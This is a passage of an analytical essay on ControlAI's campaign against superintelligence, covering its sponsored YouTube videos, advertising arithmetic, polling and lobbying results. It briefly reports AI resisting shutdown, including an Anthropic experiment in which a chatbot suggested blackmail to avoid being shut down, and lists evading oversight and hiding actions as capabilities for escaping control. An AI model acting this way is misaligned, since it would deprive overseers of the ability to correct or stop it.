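Green doesn't hold ControlAI's view. He told the Washington Post in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took all the views seriously and called himself a very optimistic person. He said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with both critics of AI hype and people who fear extinction, so his interest in the subject doesn't depend on ControlAI's money. But someone who watched only the sponsored episode might reasonably assume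 that Green found its most alarming claims convincing.

Dave Farina, who runs the channel Professor Dave Explains, was more open about his doubts. He had ended an earlier video by asking viewers to support ControlAI, and later interviewed Miotti about the objections that video had received. Farina began by saying he didn't know exactly what his position was, and admitted during the conversation that he knew little about tech. By the end he was "definitely convinced of a credible extinction risk".

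In the interview, Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, responded to the propaganda charge. Miotti agreed that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their technology is, but doubted that talk of extinction was part of the sales pitch, because anyone who took it seriously would stop the companies from building superintelligence, and their valuations would fall. If Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, Miotti said, nobody would dismiss it as a way to advertise the next iPhone. The reply is sensible, although executives who expect governments to do nothing could exaggerate the danger with little risk to their companies.

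Miotti responded to the charge of distraction by saying that society can deal with several AI problems at once, and that AI companies gain when campaigners argue over which matters most. This is true of society as a whole, but less so of a single SciShow episode, where time spent on extinction can't be spent on anything else. Farina mostly agreed with the answers and seldom pressed Miotti further, so the interview explains ControlAI's arguments well but doesn't test them hard.

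Viewers can allow for a sponsor's influence only if they know about it. Under American guidance on commercial endorsements, creators should disclose payment clearly in the video as well as the description. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority generally requires creators to label a post clearly as an advert if an organisation both paid for it and had some control over its content. These rules developed mainly around products, and it is less certain how far they cover a non-profit that asks people to write to their lawmakers, but they are still a useful standard.

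Rational Animations partly meets it. The narrator thanks ControlAI aloud, but only after the argument ends, when some viewers have left, and says "support" without mentioning money. If ControlAI paid, its work on the script would probably count as control under the British test. Goldenberg's description for MinuteEarth includes a link to ControlAI but no statement of whether the group paid or helped. This doesn't prove a breach, because viewers could have learned of any payment from a spoken line or YouTube's own "includes paid promotion" label. ControlAI announced the SciShow episode as a partnership, a vaguer word than the newspaper's "sponsored".

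### Titles and the experts who disagree

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry say no scientific evidence supports claims of imminent danger to humanity. They think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The systems would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, though AI agents have recently done some alarming things on their own.

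Much of this disagreement is about the word "imminent". In their script, Frost and Miotti don't say that current AI could kill everyone, and they admit that nobody knows when a more dangerous kind might arrive. Some experts expect it soon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Numbers like this are personal judgements, but they come from people who know the systems well. Video makers can fairly say that some leading experts fear extinction, but they should also say that many others don't.

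The titles are harder to defend. *We've Lost Control of AI* says something has already happened that the International AI Safety Report considers beyond today's systems. Another ControlAI collaboration is titled *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick is presumably to contact a lawmaker, which Miotti told Farina takes less than five minutes, and one message is very unlikely to save anybody's life. Many more people see a title in a list of suggestions than watch the video, so most of them never hear any qualifications it contains.

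Creators have a strong reason to write such titles anyway. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety on the channel Species, published one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views.

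## Buying advertising and measuring the response

Paid adverts let ControlAI choose its own words and audience, which it can't do when it works through a creator. It has published very little about the adverts it has run since it turned to superintelligence in late 2024. In an April 2026 plan asking donors for a budget of $50 million a year, its leaders put the group's current reach in the United States at about 200 million impressions. An impression is one showing of an advert or post, so one person can account for dozens. The figure includes both paid and unpaid (organic) impressions, but the plan doesn't separate them or give dates, platforms, wording or spending for past adverts.

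ControlAI's advertising spending can only be guessed at. Advertisers usually quote prices as a CPM, the cost of a thousand impressions. At $9, the YouTube average that ControlAI uses, 200 million impressions would have cost $1.8 million if all of them were paid. If most were organic, ControlAI spent far less.

ControlAI's adverts may resemble its home page, which has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" above a "Take action" button. The page's code includes a tag that proves to Facebook who owns the site. Advertisers on Facebook often take this step, so ControlAI may have advertised there. lgonza, who co-wrote an evaluation of ControlAI for the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about a quarter of ControlAI's mailing list is in the UK and the rest in the US, so it has probably advertised mainly in those two countries.

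Public advert libraries could in principle show how much ControlAI spends on adverts and what they say. Transformer used Meta's Ad Library in *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* to report that the American Edge Project had spent between $150,000 and $190,000 from February to June on more than 150 Facebook adverts against AI regulation, and to quote their wording. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for ControlAI.

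Google's advert library lists who paid for each advert, with approximate spending, targeting and reach. But according to a research guide from Tufts University, it covers adverts that feature a federal candidate or officeholder, so a YouTube advert that warns of extinction and doesn't mention a politician may never appear there. This is a serious gap because ControlAI's plan uses prices from YouTube, which Google owns.

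### What $16 million would buy

ControlAI would spend $16 million of the $50 million on advertising space. The number of impressions is the spending divided by the CPM (the cost per thousand impressions), multiplied by 1,000. ControlAI uses $9 as a typical YouTube CPM, with a range of $3 to $23. The table also shows how many times each American adult would see an advert if ControlAI spread the impressions evenly over about 267 million people.

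| CPM | Impressions for $16 million | Per US adult, if all $16 million goes to the US | Per US adult, if 60% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 20 | 12 |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 7 | 4 |
| $23 | 0.7 billion | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The last column accounts for a footnote in which ControlAI assumes that 60% of its advertising money will go to the US. It isn't clear whether the $16 million is the American share or the total. If it is the total, it would buy about 1.1 billion American impressions at the typical price, roughly half of ControlAI's goal of 2 billion.

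ControlAI calls 2 billion impressions a tenfold increase on its current 200 million. But the 200 million includes organic reach, while the $16 million calculation covers only paid impressions, so paid advertising would have to grow more than tenfold. ControlAI also relies on other people's estimates of YouTube prices, which is odd because it has bought adverts itself, and what it paid for them would be better evidence.

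ControlAI assumes that a person must see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, so an average of three or four showings would be too few. This assumption is a common rule of thumb in marketing and has some academic support. ControlAI therefore suggests concentrating on fewer people. On its cautious estimate of 800 million impressions, a tenth of American adults could see the adverts about 30 times each, enough to show them three messages ten times each, while the other 90% would see none. ControlAI also expects adverts to keep having an effect after dozens of showings, but it admits that no research supports this. Most studies of repetition concern products, and ControlAI argues that people take longer to absorb an unfamiliar and complicated idea.

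Impressions grow more slowly than spending as an advertising campaign gets larger. With a total budget of $500 million or more, ControlAI could spend roughly $480 million on adverts, about 30 times as much as in the smaller campaign. It thinks this would probably bring 10 to 15 times the impressions, but only 4 times in the worst case. The cautious estimate for the smaller campaign is 800 million impressions at a CPM of $20. The worst case for the larger one is therefore 3.2 billion impressions, or about 12 per adult, at an average CPM of $150, which is over seven times as much per impression.

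Sixteen million dollars is also small compared with what AI companies spend on advertising. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on traditional television adverts promoting AI in 2025, about 24 times as much. OpenAI's Super Bowl advert that year cost about $14 million. ControlAI says it isn't sure a Super Bowl advert would be a good use of its money even if it could afford one.

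### From an impression to a lawmaker's inbox

ControlAI wants a viewer to visit its website, leave an email address and then write to a lawmaker. It loses most people at each step, starting with the advert. On LessWrong, *rcc's Shortform* (2026) argues that an advert about superintelligence from another group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so a viewer has to visit the website to hear the argument. A reply pointed out that many people already distrust AI companies and know the basic idea.

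Neither commenter had figures on how many viewers clicked. Still, rcc's test is sensible, and ControlAI's headline does fairly well on it. The headline names extinction as the danger, gives experts' concern as a reason to take it seriously, and leaves the definition of superintelligence for later.

In the April plan, ControlAI put its mailing list at 180,000 people, or one for every 1,100 of its 200 million impressions. This rate is rough, because some subscribers came from creators' videos or live outside the US. To reach its goal of 2 million supporters within a year from 2 billion impressions, ControlAI would have to keep recruiting at about the same rate, although the people who are easiest to recruit have presumably joined already. If it showed the adverts to only a tenth of American adults and all 2 million supporters came from that group, about one in thirteen of those adults would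 have to sign up.

ControlAI puts its action rate, the share of people who do what an email asks, at around 2% for emails asking subscribers to contact a lawmaker, or about 3,600 people per email. If the rate is the same in every country, the proportions lgonza gives imply roughly six people in each US House district and between one and two for each British MP. A lawmaker's office would hardly notice so few messages. With 2 million subscribers, the same rate would mean 40,000 people acting on each email, or more than 90 per House district if they all lived in the US. ControlAI considers it safe to assume that the rate won't fall tenfold as the list grows. If it did, 4,000 people would act on each email, barely more than today.

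By April, over 30,000 supporters had sent more than 200,000 messages, or nearly seven each. An American has two senators and one representative, so somebody who writes to all three sends three messages. Andrea Miotti had reported 160,000 messages in the results up to January, also from "30,000+" people. Both figures for people are rounded down, so there may be some newcomers they don't show, but much of the growth seems to have come from existing supporters writing again. Lawmakers may take more notice of a constituent who keeps writing, but the number of people is the better measure of how far the campaign has spread. ControlAI's page about its American work displays the number of messages, with a total of over 195,000. About 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks, and this smaller group is probably more valuable.

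Little evidence connects the messages to what lawmakers do, and it comes from Britain. ControlAI says on its home page that more than 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". According to lgonza, British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and the emails alone had won an estimated 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures. The emails therefore explain only a small part of the support, with roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. They may also have persuaded some lawmakers to accept a briefing and sign afterwards, which the estimate would not count.

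In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, urges people to write to, call and visit their representatives, who he says take "personal, effortful contact" very seriously. Online tools like ControlAI's increase the number of messages by making them easier to send, so each message probably has less influence.

### What the counts leave out

These counts don't show whether anybody changed their mind. A person can see an advert thirty times and believe none of it. Somebody else might come to fear superintelligence, tell their friends and vote accordingly without ever giving ControlAI an email address. Many of the people who wrote to lawmakers may have been worried before they saw an advert.

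The simplest way to look for a change of belief is to ask the same people the same questions twice. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this with 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They asked about the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, how confident people were in their estimates, and how high a global priority the problem should be. ControlAI could use the same questions with people who see its ads before YouTube videos, but it couldn't learn much about them from the Harvard results, because people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are a different group.

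ControlAI would also need to know what would have happened without the adverts, and national polls can't show that. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has barely changed since, including while ControlAI was advertising, and was 52% again in June 2026. Yet Semafor reports a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. A campaigner could cite the second poll and a critic the first, but neither shows whether the adverts had any effect.

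A better test would be to advertise in some randomly chosen towns, leave out others, and poll both. ControlAI plans to run A/B tests, in which an advertiser shows two versions of an advert to similar groups and keeps the better one. It wants to finish each round in about two weeks, instead of the three months that less ambitious teams may take. These tests can show which advert gets more clicks, but they can't show whether the campaign changes anyone's beliefs unless some people see no advert.

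### How people can fear extinction and rank it last

Polls on extinction from AI seem to conflict. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

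The two findings come from different questions. Quinnipiac's respondents could say they were concerned about extinction and about everything else too, whereas a ranking forces people to put something last, so a widely shared concern can still rank at the bottom. YouGov found the same pattern in a survey about technology in general, where 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

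Seismic also tested messages, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest score overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives.

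This is the best direct evidence against ControlAI's choice of message, but it measures which message people prefer, not what they then do. In the researchers' own focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. ControlAI also doesn't need a message that suits the average person. It has built its list from a tiny fraction of the people it reached, and a theme that most respondents ranked last could still be the one that moves a small minority to write to Congress. Testing this would require running adverts on jobs and on extinction side by side and counting the messages to Congress that each produced. ControlAI is unlikely to run that test because it has a rule against campaigning on other harms.

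Trippenbach and colleagues also write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic survey showing a fall to 36%, which is hard to reconcile with that. The questions or dates may differ, but the steadier figure weakens the argument against ControlAI based on a supposed collapse in concern.

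The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) points to a more serious problem for ControlAI. In its poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who said it was likely.

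These voters are a reason to doubt Alfour's decision to skip persuasion, because they already say they expect extinction, yet most don't act as if they care very much. Perhaps they gave the answer lightly, or think nothing can be done. Either way, telling them about the danger again may not help. Wiblin's diagnosis fits the polls better than Miotti's "massive awareness gap". Wiblin writes that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that "it isn't yet extremely important to them". Adverts might still change that by showing people that experts share their fear and that a ban is possible, and ControlAI does include a ban among the things it wants viewers to remember. But it should then judge the adverts by how high people rank the issue, because awareness could rise a lot without affecting votes.

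ControlAI estimates that with $50 million a year it would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). One condition is that the issue becomes one of the ten most important in the US and two or three other large countries. The plan was first posted as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One reader downvoted it and called the title clickbait, because ControlAI says in a footnote that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. ControlAI changed the title, and the reader withdrew the downvote.

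### A comparison with eight other campaigns

The evaluation that lgonza co-wrote compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns that sought political support, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate law and the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership. The evaluators looked at each campaign's number of supporters, time taken, staff and starting advantages. They found that ControlAI was among the fastest and cheapest, with 125 signatories in sixteen months and about three full-time staff on the work.

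Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They took their data on ControlAI from its own reports and staff, and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

By the evaluators' figures, ControlAI signed up MPs at less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That is about 46 MPs in sixteen months, or three a month. The People's Pledge, with a similar number of staff, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months, or seven a month. The evaluators reasonably reply that the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, 61% public support before it began and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, while ControlAI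 started with no contacts and a subject few people had heard of.

The evaluation covers lobbying and leaves out ControlAI's media work, so it gives donors no reason to pay for adverts. If anything, it is evidence against paying for them, because the evaluators credit the briefings with most of the signatures and say that the surge in emails came too late to explain them. Two of the other campaigns tell us more about public pressure. The Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and a climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the launch. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters for its Climate Vote project but had only a modest direct effect on parliament. Both campaigns reached far more people in one country than the 30,000 who have written through ControlAI in two, but only the Big Ask got a law. It had a coalition of more than 100 organisations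 behind it and asked MPs for a specific bill.

### Whether awareness could speed up the race

Some people who share ControlAI's fears think publicity could make things worse. In the discussion of the April plan, one reader argued that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, because ambitious people heard that the technology was dangerously powerful and decided to build it themselves. The reader argued that governments might do the same, because a politician's job is to get power, and one who grasps what AI can do will want it for the military and for social control.

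ControlAI replied that the founders did what their jobs inclined them to do. Altman, an entrepreneur, started a company, and Amodei, an AI researcher, kept researching AI. It argued that democratic governments spread decisions over many people, which ought to favour caution if those people understand that superintelligence would escape their control instead of giving them power. The reader answered that politicians have inclinations too. Someone else said politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons, and another commenter replied that it had also worked very well for creating them.

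History supports the objection to some extent. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he was worried about AI, so a sincere warning can have this effect. But the objection applies more to private briefings for officials than to adverts. Few people who see a YouTube advert could start an AI company or a weapons programme. The reader who raised the objection also wanted a mass movement strong enough to overrule those at the top, and advertising is supposed to help create roughly that.

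Adverts carry some of the same risk, though, because politicians see them too. ControlAI describes superintelligence as more powerful than any nation and says that no method exists to control it. A minister who believes the first claim but not the second has a reason to build it before a rival does.
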